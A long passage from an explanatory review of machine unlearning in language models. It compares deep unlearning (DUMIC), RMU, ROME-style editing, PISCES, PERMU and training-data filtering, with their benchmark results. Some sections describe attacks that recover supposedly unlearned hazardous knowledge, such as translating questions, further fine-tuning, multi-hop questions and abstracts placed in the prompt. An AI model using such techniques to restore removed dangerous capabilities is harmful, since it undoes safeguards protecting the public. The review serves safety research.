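Two models could also give the same answers but react differently to the same edit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with people. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a bill and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Ms Smith will vote for the bill if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the bill, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob does not.

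Logic alone does not determine which supporting belief a person should give up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry, and giving up the least useful. A developer needs a similar ranking to choose between removing the fact about who Wyatt's father is and the fact about who Camila's husband is.

The comparison has limits, because the logical theory assumes that someone can write down all the beliefs, which nobody can do for a language model. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) describes twelve open problems in changing what a model believes, some of which concern whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

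### A test with an invented family

Real knowledge bases have gaps. For example, one might list country A as a neighbour of country B but not the reverse. To test deep unlearning on facts they fully controlled, Wu and colleagues therefore created EDU-RELAT, a dataset about 100 fictitious people in a four-generation family network. It contains 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules for deducing family relationships from one another.

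They trained four language models on these facts: GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. They tried to make each model forget 55 target family facts, one at a time, using four methods. Three were gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and task-vector subtraction. The fourth, Who's Harry Potter, overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then makes the words that became more likely in the copy less likely in the original model's output.

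No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest. Its recall was 0.75 when accuracy had to be at least 0.8, and its accuracy was 0.77 when recall had to be at least 0.8. Who's Harry Potter did far worse, with accuracy between 0.07 and 0.21 under the same recall requirement. Even an accuracy of 0.8 means losing about 140 of the 700 facts to forget one.

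Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage. Removing the supporting facts as well did more damage, mostly to facts similar to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family facts. The Llama models also did better than the two smaller ones under every method except Who's Harry Potter. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models may better capture how facts are connected, but they did not test this.

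These models are small and old by 2026 standards. For each method, the researchers also put only the target on the forget list, so the experiment did not test whether developers can remove supporting facts by listing them too. Forgetting spread to neighbouring facts, but it was not concentrated on the ones that implied the target. A developer who knew which facts those were could add them to the list.

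### Finding the supporting facts and choosing which to cut

Removing the supporting facts from a real model requires finding them first. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes searching for them after unlearning by questioning the model to collect facts related to the target, then having a more powerful language model judge whether the target still follows from them. The judge also needs the unlearned model's confidence in each fact, because a model's knowledge is often partial.

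In September 2026 several of the same researchers turned this kind of search into a method of removal. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, call it Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC). DUMIC starts from a conclusion and works back to the premises. They contrast this with earlier work on editing connected facts, in which researchers change a premise and check whether its consequences change too.

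One of their examples is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings. To find supporting facts, the program prompts the model for facts about Ron and records every person or thing in the answer. The model may also associate Ron with names that aren't in the answer. To find these, the program uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. For each name, the program prompts the model to state how it is related to Ron, if at all. The program then repeats the process from each new name until it reaches Ginny or hits a limit on the number of steps.

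A chain of facts linking Ron to Ginny does not always show that they are siblings, since it might show only that they both know Harry. So a language model judges whether the facts in each chain are enough by themselves to support the target, and the program discards the chains that fail. It combines the rest into a network and tests the original model on every fact, using multiple-choice questions that include "Unknown" as an option. It keeps only the facts that the original model answers correctly and with enough confidence. Wang and colleagues adjust the confidence figures beforehand to better match how often the model is right.

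The last step is to choose which facts to remove. Each fact has a weight equal to the model's confidence in it, and the program searches for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path from Ron to Ginny. These facts and the target form the forget set, which the developer can use with any ordinary unlearning method.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is 95% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% confident that he is Ginny's father. It is 75% confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 85% confident that she is Ginny's mother. One path runs through Arthur and another through Molly, so the cut has to remove at least one fact from each path. The last column also assumes that the model is 97% confident that Arthur and Molly are married.

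| What the model forgets | Cost | Cost if it knows of the marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Both of Ron's parents | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Both of Ginny's parents | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Ginny's father and Ron's mother | 1.55 | 2.52 |
| Ron's father and Ginny's mother | 1.80 | 2.77 |

Without the fact that Ron's father is married to Ginny's mother, the minimum cut removes the facts about who Ginny's father and Ron's mother are. With the marriage included, that cut leaves another path open. The program would have to remove the marriage as well, so the minimum cut becomes forgetting both of Ginny's parents. Either way, hiding one sibling relationship makes the model lose some knowledge of who somebody's parents are. If the search had missed the marriage, the program would have chosen the first cut and left that path open. The full story needs a larger cut, since Ron has several brothers who are also Ginny's brothers,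 and each provides another path.

DUMIC partly addresses Bogen and colleagues' objection that somebody has to turn a request into a list, because a program writes the list. The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on one of the two models tested and 158 seconds on the other. But the choice of what to remove is still somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues use the model's confidence in a fact as a stand-in for the harm that removing it would do. Confidence plays the same role as Gärdenfors's ranking, but it is not the same as how useful the fact is to anyone. In Lucy's case, DUMIC would remove John's address whenever the model was less sure of it than of Lucy's visit.

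### What the cuts achieved

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They extracted 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books to serve as a reference. For each model, they chose as targets the 100 facts it knew that had the most supporting paths. They then compared three forget sets:

- the 100 targets alone, which is superficial unlearning
- the targets and every supporting fact that the search found, 616 facts in total for Qwen and 639 for Gemma
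- the targets and the minimum cut, 236 facts for Qwen and 232 for Gemma.

Wang and colleagues' main measure, the Unlearning Effectiveness Score, depends on how much unlearning weakens the supporting paths in the reference data. Inferring the target from a path requires every fact on it, so they define the path's strength as the model's lowest confidence in any of those facts. If the model gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown" after unlearning, the path scores 1. Otherwise, its score is the proportion by which its strength has fallen. The final score averages these over the paths for each target, then over the targets.

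A separate measure, local utility, is the share of nearby facts, excluding the supporting ones, that the model answers the same way as before unlearning. The results below are for gradient ascent and for NPO with a retain-set loss, two of the five methods tested. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 0.900 on the reasoning test and Gemma scored 0.814.

| Model and method | Forget set | Effectiveness | Local utility | Reasoning |
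|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
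| | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

The minimum cut weakened the supporting paths more than superficial unlearning did, for all five methods and both models. It usually did less damage than removing every supporting fact. The best result came from NPO with a retain set on Qwen, where the cut raised effectiveness from 0.555 to 0.883 while local utility fell only from 0.948 to 0.891. On Gemma, the same method reached an effectiveness of only 0.583, leaving the supporting paths much stronger.

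Gradient ascent's perfect score on Gemma shows a weakness in the measure. Every wrong answer counts as a broken path, so a model too damaged to answer the questions gets a perfect score for forgetting. After gradient ascent, Gemma no longer gave any of its earlier answers about nearby facts, and its reasoning score was zero.

Superficial unlearning scored as high as 0.799, even though nobody had tried to remove the supporting facts. Part of that score probably comes from the same damage to neighbouring facts that Wu and colleagues found. The choice of targets may also have raised it, because they come from a closely connected set of characters, and unlearning one target may remove a fact that supports another.

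Some of DUMIC's advantage came from having more examples to train on. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by enlarging the superficial forget set to 236 examples, the same number as for the minimum cut. The advantage for NPO with a retain set then shrank from 0.328 to 0.167, and for gradient ascent from 0.127 to 0.055. DUMIC was still more effective with all five methods, but its local utility was lower with all five.

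The results were much weaker with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. On Qwen, superficial unlearning with LoRA scored between −0.643 and 0.109. A negative score means that, on balance, the model became *more* confident in the supporting facts. The two lowest scores came from the methods with a retain-set loss. That could be because the retain set contained supporting facts or very similar ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The minimum cut improved every score, to between −0.051 and 0.789. Gradient ascent scored highest, but the model's reasoning score fell from 0.900 to 0.622.

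DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, when all the weights could be trained, average effectiveness was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. For one method, a simplified version of NPO, effectiveness fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues think the search may have found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the additional targets. This matters because a company that receives deletion requests would have to handle far more than 200 facts.

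The search was incomplete even for the 100 main targets. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 in the reference data, and it found none for 7 of the targets. For those 7, DUMIC did the same as superficial unlearning. Without the Jacobian lens, the search would have found no path for 24 of the 100 targets.

Averaging the paths also hides the ones that survive. Wang and colleagues' own definition of complete deep unlearning requires every supporting path to be weak. On Qwen, each target had about 32 paths in the reference data, so an effectiveness of 0.926 could mean that two paths per target were fully intact, and a person would need only one to work out the target.

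### Protecting the neighbours instead

In March 2026 another group used a map of connected facts for nearly the opposite purpose. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, introduced a benchmark built from two public collections of facts, Wikidata and ConceptNet, along with an unlearning method called NEDS. Where DUMIC looks for neighbouring facts to remove, NEDS looks for neighbouring facts to protect. It combines NPO's forgetting term with ordinary training on up to ten facts $(x_n,y_n)$ that are closely related to the target:

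$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta)-\lambda\sum_{n}w_n\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n).$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the protection, and $w_n$ is the weight given to each neighbour. The aim is to stop a model from forgetting someone's profession when it unlearns their date of birth. But the method does not distinguish neighbours that imply the target from those that don't, so it may train the model to keep facts that DUMIC would remove.

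Dahal and colleagues trained only on direct questions about the targets, then tested with questions that take two or three steps to answer. In the surprising main result, NEDS scored a perfect 1.000 for forgetting on these multi-hop questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.406 for NPO alone. But it kept less unrelated knowledge, scoring 0.698 to NPO's 0.938. On Mistral-7B, the two methods were practically equal on multi-hop questions, at 0.999 and 0.998, and NEDS kept more unrelated knowledge. Mistral had already scored 0.582 for "forgetting" on these questions before any unlearning, because it got so many of them wrong.

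The forgetting score measures only how little the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. A model could score perfectly by avoiding that answer, even if it retained every fact that implies it. Dahal and colleagues argue that NEDS removes the knowledge rather than hiding it, partly because the model never refuses to answer. Their other measurements make this claim doubtful. On Llama, the average probability of the forgotten answers to multi-hop questions fell only from 0.882 to 0.753.

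Another experiment in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the main result. Dahal and colleagues tested how badly chosen neighbours affect NEDS. With well-chosen neighbours, it scored only 0.062 for forgetting on direct questions and 0.223 on multi-hop questions, and they don't explain why these figures are so much lower than in the main result. Replacing 80% of the neighbours with random entities raised the multi-hop score to 0.355. They interpret this as a sign that weaker protection lets forgetting spread further along chains of reasoning. If so, protecting a target's neighbours makes it harder for the model to forget what those neighbours imply.

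NEDS did not always protect neighbouring facts either. On RWKU, an older benchmark about real people, accuracy on them fell from 90.7% to 57.7%, while NPO kept it at 86.7%. Dahal and colleagues attribute this to neighbours that were too entangled with the targets. But the examples they protected in that experiment came from general tests of ability rather than from a map of related facts. They also found everyday associations, such as what an object is used for, considerably harder to remove than facts from Wikidata.

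### Inferences that no rule or path covers

Deep unlearning blocks only the deductions that its rules describe, and people can make others. In EDU-RELAT, Wu and colleagues gave each child the father's surname if the father is in the network, and usually a parent's birthplace. Suppose a method removes the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt Ross and the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. The rule about husbands and fathers can then no longer be used to deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. But the model retains the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and anyone asking about Wyatt Ross has to mention his surname. They could reasonably guess that he is the couple's son, especially if his birth year and birthplace fit. None of the 48 rules covers this guess, so it doesn't affect the method's recall.

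DUMIC is more flexible, because a language model judges which paths support the target and can accept links that nobody wrote down as a rule. But it considers only paths that the search has found. Wang and colleagues also base its score on how confident the unlearned model is in each supporting fact, one question at a time. The score does not cover whether the model can work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings when asked to reason step by step. A model might fail a multiple-choice question about Ginny's father and still recall him in a longer answer.

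There is some evidence that models can infer forgotten facts from supporting facts left in place. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports attempts to recover forgotten facts from models after unlearning, without giving them any new information. Multi-hop questions recovered the facts more often than direct questions did with five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on most of the models. These methods did not remove the supporting facts, so the result strengthens the case for removing them, but it does not show how a model would fare after a minimum cut.

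Values inferred from many observations are a harder problem, because they may have no short list of supporting facts. The woman whose posts about buses, shops and weather reveal her home town is an example. Suppose she has written 300 posts and any 20 of them are enough to identify the town. A developer could leave no more than 19, so even a minimum cut would remove 281 posts. Most real cases don't have an exact threshold like this one.

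DUMIC's measure of a path's strength does not suit this kind of evidence either. It treats every fact on a path as necessary, so that weakening one weakens the whole path. That is correct for Ron, Arthur and Ginny, but the model can lose any one of the posts and still make nearly the same guess from the others.

The approach is least suited to abilities. DUMIC looks for paths between two named things linked by a relation, such as Ron and Ginny linked by "sibling of". The ability to plan a chemical synthesis has no such endpoints. A developer could break it down into separate facts, such as the formula of one toxin or a step in making it, and search for what supports each of them. But if a formula follows from school chemistry, making it impossible to infer would require removing some of that chemistry.

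## The view that a whole concept can be erased inside the model

Some researchers hope to remove a whole concept or ability without searching for the facts that support it. Each layer of a language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation or representation. If the model uses the same representation whenever it deals with a concept, damaging that representation should spoil every answer that depends on it, including answers nobody thought to list.

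A developer who damaged the model's representation of Lucy might block the conclusion about Washington without altering John's address in the model, or even knowing that the address mattered. But the model would also lose its other information about Lucy. The method would fail if the model could reach the same conclusion without using the damaged representation, for instance from a question about John's visitors.

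### Scrambling activations

The best-known method of this kind is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. Their benchmark contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They kept the questions out of the unlearning data because they wanted a method that could remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge from limited samples.

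RMU needs only text about the subject. For biology, the forget set $D_F$ consisted of research papers, and the retain set $D_R$ was general text from Wikipedia. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at one chosen layer when the edited model processes $t$, a word or part of a word, and let $h_0(t)$ be the original model's activations. The developer picks a random direction $u$ and a number $c$, and keeps both fixed. RMU then minimises

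$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

The first term pushes the activations for every word of forget text towards the same meaningless, unusually large vector, which later layers have trouble processing. The second term penalises any change to the activations on the retain text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, which lower the probability of particular answers, this objective doesn't include any answers.

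On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi-34B's accuracy dropped from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and by two points on MMLU.

Li and colleagues had also held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr was about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that RMU's effect spreads across a subject. It is weaker evidence about latent information, because the forget set contained papers that the question writers had used for the public questions, and those papers may well have stated the answers to some of the private ones.

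Li and colleagues built the benchmark from questions about the precursors and components of weapons, reasoning that a model without knowledge of the components would be less able to help make the weapon. Removing that knowledge could work for an ability that has no short list of premises. But a low score on the questions does not show whether the model could work out the components again from the ordinary biology it keeps.

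RMU also removed some introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. Adding harmless text about those subjects to the retain set to preserve this knowledge made RMU perform worse, apparently because the text retaught some of what the method was removing. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Bogen and colleagues had raised a similar worry about deleting the school chemistry curriculum.

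*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) presents a later variant that disturbs only selected features of the activations. The paper criticises RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately when dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap.

If RMU destroyed a representation that every line of reasoning needs, it should make all types of question about equally hard. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* compared six methods on direct questions and six types of multi-hop question, using three models. How much a model forgot depended heavily on the type of question, and RMU's results varied more from model to model than those of methods such as gradient ascent. With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, questions that a model can answer by eliminating alternatives were among the hardest to suppress. In several cases, these three methods made a model better at some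 types of multi-hop question.

How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on how the questions are worded. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions after RMU rose from 14.6% to 29.3% when they translated the questions into Hindi. This was mostly because the model answered more often. Among the questions it did answer, accuracy fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. They also found that further training on unrelated text restored most of the lost accuracy, which is more serious because it suggests that RMU may hide knowledge instead of deleting it.

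### Editing one fact in the weights

Locate-and-edit methods change a few chosen weights to alter a particular fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ROME, in 2022. It treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of the model's middle layers as a memory. The matrix takes a key $k$, which represents a subject such as Lucy, and returns a value $Wk$, which carries information about her to later layers.

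ROME first finds a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. For unlearning, the developer can choose an uninformative one. ROME then looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for the subject's key $k_*$, while changing as little as possible for a large collection of other keys $K$ with values $V$:

$$\min_{\hat{W}}\ \lVert \hat{W}K-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{W}k_*=v_*.$$

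This has an exact solution. With $C=KK^{\top}$, the edit changes the value that the memory returns for any key $k$ by

$$(\hat{W}-W)\,k=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*).$$

The fraction equals 1 for the subject's own key and is close to 0 for keys that have little in common with it. The edit can therefore carry over to a rephrased question about Lucy, which produces nearly the same key, but the method is designed to leave other subjects alone. If the model retrieves John's address with John's key, an edit to Lucy's whereabouts will hardly affect that address. The objective includes nothing to identify facts that imply the target or follow from it.

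ROME's successors mostly handle more facts with less damage. MEMIT, from 2023, spreads many edits over several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2025, allows only changes that leave the values for a sample of protected keys unchanged. This helps preserve unrelated knowledge, but it would also preserve any supporting fact in the sample. On everyday associations, Dahal and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and another editing method, WISE, seemed to do better than gradient ascent and NPO. Their experiment did not include multi-hop questions, so it does not show whether the edits affected anything beyond those associations.

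### Finding a concept's features

To make a model forget uranium by editing facts one at a time, a developer would have to list and edit everything the model knows about it, as Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. Their method, PISCES, searches the weights for the concept instead.

PISCES works on the same kind of layer as ROME. Such a layer outputs a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where the vectors $v_i$ are part of the model's weights and the numbers $a_i$ depend on the text. One vector may contribute to several concepts, so deleting whole vectors would do unnecessary damage. PISCES therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of many features, ideally each with a single meaning.

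For every feature, the program lists the words that the feature makes most or least likely, then selects the features whose lists mainly concern the target. The researchers check the selection by hand. Let $m_f^i$ be the strength of feature $f$ in vector $i$, and $\hat{m}_f$ its greatest strength in any vector. PISCES replaces $m_f^i$ with $-\mu\hat{m}_f$ wherever $m_f^i\geq\tau\hat{m}_f$, which pushes the vector away from the concept, and converts the result back into weights. The threshold $\tau$ limits how many vectors are edited, because each conversion introduces a small error and these errors build up.

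Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, with 50 open questions about each. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. In the table, 100% means a model did as well as before the edit. ELM, another unlearning method, uses LoRA and bases its changes on the model's own output probabilities.

| Method | Gemma 2: target concept | Gemma 2: similar subjects | Llama 3.1: target concept | Llama 3.1: similar subjects |
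|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 7.7% | 87.6% |
| RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 8.3% | 86.7% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 21.2% | 71.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 24.5% | 58.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 40.1% | 73.6% | 77.2% |

PISCES needed no list of facts, and it removed most of the information the models could produce about a concept while preserving most of their knowledge of similar concepts. This is the strongest result here for erasing a whole concept. Its advantage over RMU was clear on Gemma but within the margin of error on Llama. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which work fact by fact, did much more damage to knowledge of similar concepts.

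The test questions measure recall of information about the concept, but not whether a model can infer that information from facts about other things. A model might no longer recall the name of Harry Potter's school, but still be able to infer it from facts about the school's other pupils.

PISCES also depends on the sparse autoencoder finding the right features. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. If the only available feature represented sport in general, removing it would erase far more than baseball. A person therefore still has to decide which features belong to the concept, much as the developer in Bogen and colleagues' example had to decide whether Halloween costumes belonged to Spiderman. In their health example, the retrained model may have no feature for $p_0$ at all, and its guess relies on features for age, illness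 and neighbourhood that are needed for predictions about everyone else.

### What PERMU means by implicit knowledge

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, asked directly whether forgetting spreads beyond the examples that a developer supplies. (They are a different group from the one that developed DUMIC.) They call the related information that should disappear with a target "implicit knowledge", and built a benchmark, UGBench, to test for it. Suppose the target is the stated fact that Lucy will visit John's house on Saturday. Their four kinds of implicit knowledge would then correspond to questions like these:

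- **Rephrased:** At whose home will Lucy be on Saturday?
- **Subject-replaced:** Where will John's cousin be on Saturday? (This refers to Lucy in another way.)
- **Relation-reversed:** Who will visit John on Saturday?
- **One-hop reasoned:** Which city will Lucy be in on Saturday?

In tests of 13 existing methods, unlearned models could still give paraphrased versions of the forgotten answers, and traces of the target facts remained in the models' middle layers.

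The paper's own method, PERMU, tries to fix this by lowering the probabilities of all the words associated with the answer together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "Washington" 60% of the time, "DC" 15% and "the capital" 10%, and gives wrong answers the other 15%. If an edit reduces only "Washington" to zero and the rest keep their proportions, "DC" rises to 37.5% and "the capital" to 25%, so the model still reveals the answer more than half the time. PERMU simulates adversarial examples to remove words related to the fact from the model's output distribution, then uses the result to guide the change to the weights. It targets a family of outputs in the hope that the effect will generalise, whereas RMU acts on the representation directly.

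The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 reports gains of up to 50.40% in forgetting the target data and 40.73% in forgetting implicit knowledge. These figures are improvements in the most favourable comparison, not the share of knowledge that a model forgot.

Most of this implicit knowledge was stated in the training data, so it is not latent information. The same stated fact answers a question that is rephrased, reversed or uses a new name for Lucy. Only the one-hop question requires an inference, and the fact to be forgotten is one of its premises. If unlearning removes that premise, the inference should fail. In Lucy's actual request, however, the fact to be forgotten was the conclusion. PERMU's headline figure therefore mainly concerns rephrasings and closely related questions, and it does not separate out the one-hop questions.

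The same confusion can arise with multi-hop questions in general. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes a test about the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The developer trains on direct questions about the fact and on reversed ones, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The test then adds indirect questions, such as how long into its flight the disaster of January 1986 happened. Answering takes two steps because the model first has to identify the shuttle, but the figure of 73 seconds is still observed information. The test shows whether indirect questions can still retrieve a fact, but not whether the model could deduce a fact that no document contained.

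It is hard to make forgetting extend even to rephrased questions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning, but far fewer on rewordings about the same claims. Forgetting also looked stronger on true-or-false than on multiple-choice questions. PERMU's gains are useful if they hold up, but they address an earlier and easier problem than inference.

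### Consequences that survive an edit

Knowledge editing, where researchers replace a fact in a model with a new one, provides the main evidence that changing a fact does not automatically change what follows from it. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that an American singer is British. The model should then also give a different answer when asked who is head of state of the singer's country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) calls such further changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them.

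It checks several kinds of consequence, including those that follow by logic, as when a new parent implies new siblings, and those that appear only in two-hop questions or when someone refers to the subject by an alias. It also checks that facts that shouldn't change stay the same. Prominent editing methods often changed the edited fact but not the facts connected to it. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on the two-hop questions. Other researchers tested questions of two, three and four steps and found that performance generally fell with more steps.

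These results are less direct evidence against concept erasure than they seem. A model fails an editing test if it does not give the *new* consequence, whether it gives the old one, a wrong one or nonsense. For unlearning, nonsense would count as forgetting, so a poor score on RippleEdits does not prove that the old consequence survived. The edits also target single facts, and ROME's objective shows that their designers tried to stop them from spreading. RMU and PISCES disrupt much more, and their effects may well reach further.

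In another respect, unlearning latent information is harder than anything RippleEdits tests, because the target can itself be inferred from other information in the model. An edit could pass every ripple test and still leave that information intact, so the model might infer the target again.

Attempts to improve ripple effects do not support the idea that no list is needed. Cohen and colleagues got their best results with in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt, and *RIPPLECOT* adds worked reasoning steps to the prompt as well. Both can help a model give up-to-date answers, but they don't change the weights, so the old information is still there when the prompt is removed. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to carry edits along chains of connected facts, but it relies on logical rules to find those chains. This is close to deep unlearning's approach, in which somebody has to supply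 the rules.

### Whether a model has beliefs to edit

Peter Hase and colleagues, in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that editing has a clearly defined goal. Some of their twelve problems concern what a model should believe after an edit. Suppose a developer changes a model so that Lucy is no longer visiting John on Saturday. Whether she will still be in Washington depends on how likely she was to be there for another reason, such as work. The original sentence does not settle this, so people who write test questions would have to decide how strongly each fact supports another. A single edit can also have too many consequences for anyone to label them all.

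Hase and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset from Wikidata for which they could use the rules of probability to calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning each new fact. They compared an edited language model with that reasoner and found that the model fell short. This test goes further than RippleEdits because it covers facts that become more or less likely as well as facts that strictly follow. Most of what a model can infer about a person's health or home town is likely rather than certain.

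Concept erasure avoids part of this criticism. A developer removing knowledge of weapons from a model does not need to specify what should replace it, and may be content if the model produces gibberish. But the difficulty returns for a single inferred fact. If Lucy had often visited Washington, a model that had forgotten everything about Saturday should still assign a fairly high probability to her being there that day. An edit that drove the probability to zero would make the model wrong in a new and suspicious way.

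According to the critique, language models also may not have stable beliefs. A model learns to imitate many writers who disagree with one another, so its answer may depend on which of them the prompt leads it to imitate. An edit might change what the model says as a helpful assistant but not what it writes when asked to continue a novel or a forum post. PISCES and RMU both assume that these answers draw on the same features or activations. If they do, one edit can affect them all, but if a fact has several partly independent representations, the developer has to find each one.

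## The view that training itself must change

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a model should know only what its intended use requires. Developers can exclude text that is dangerous in itself from the training data. This is harder when a model develops a dangerous ability by combining documents that each look harmless, because no single document stands out as the one to exclude.

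Casper also doubted that developers could reliably remove such an ability afterwards. Fine-tuning corrects a model's outputs, but a model can change them while keeping most of the mechanisms that produced them. Those mechanisms also have other uses, because training compresses a huge amount of text into weights that help predict all of it. The weights that help a model plan a chemical synthesis probably also help it with chemistry homework.

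On this view, a developer who wants to remove an ability has to change how the model learns. Researchers have tried leaving the relevant text out of the training data, steering what a model learns from that text into weights they can delete, and using an unlearned model to teach a fresh one.

### Leaving text out of the training data

Casper later worked on a large test of data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without text related to biological threats.

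Their filter began with a list of terms that another language model had picked from the biology papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so they passed. The strict version of the filter deleted the flagged documents. A milder version did the same for most of training, but in the last stage it sent them to a small classifier, which kept nearly half. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

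The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. When they could see all four options at once, filtering worked less well than the best method for suppressing knowledge after training. But the effect of filtering lasted longer. The filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could resist.

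Bogen and colleagues had warned that a boundary wide enough to work might remove too much. The strict filter set a wide boundary because it deleted documents for the terms they contained, regardless of their meaning, but O'Brien and colleagues still found no loss in unrelated abilities. Unlike deep unlearning, filtering by subject also deletes many supporting facts without anyone having to identify them.

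It is less clear how much the models could still infer. The flagged terms came from a collection that included papers behind the test questions, so a filtered model had probably never read many of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether it could derive them from the ordinary biology left in its training data. The models were also weak by current standards. They were trained only until the unfiltered one got half of the benchmark's biology questions right, and a more capable model might infer more from the same data.

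Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt, such as a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, prevented this. But no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with an abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. They expect it to work less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. Hacking requires both some precise knowledge and a general skill with software, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

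### Why filtering did less to hacking than to biology

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) places it among models with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights, so it first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

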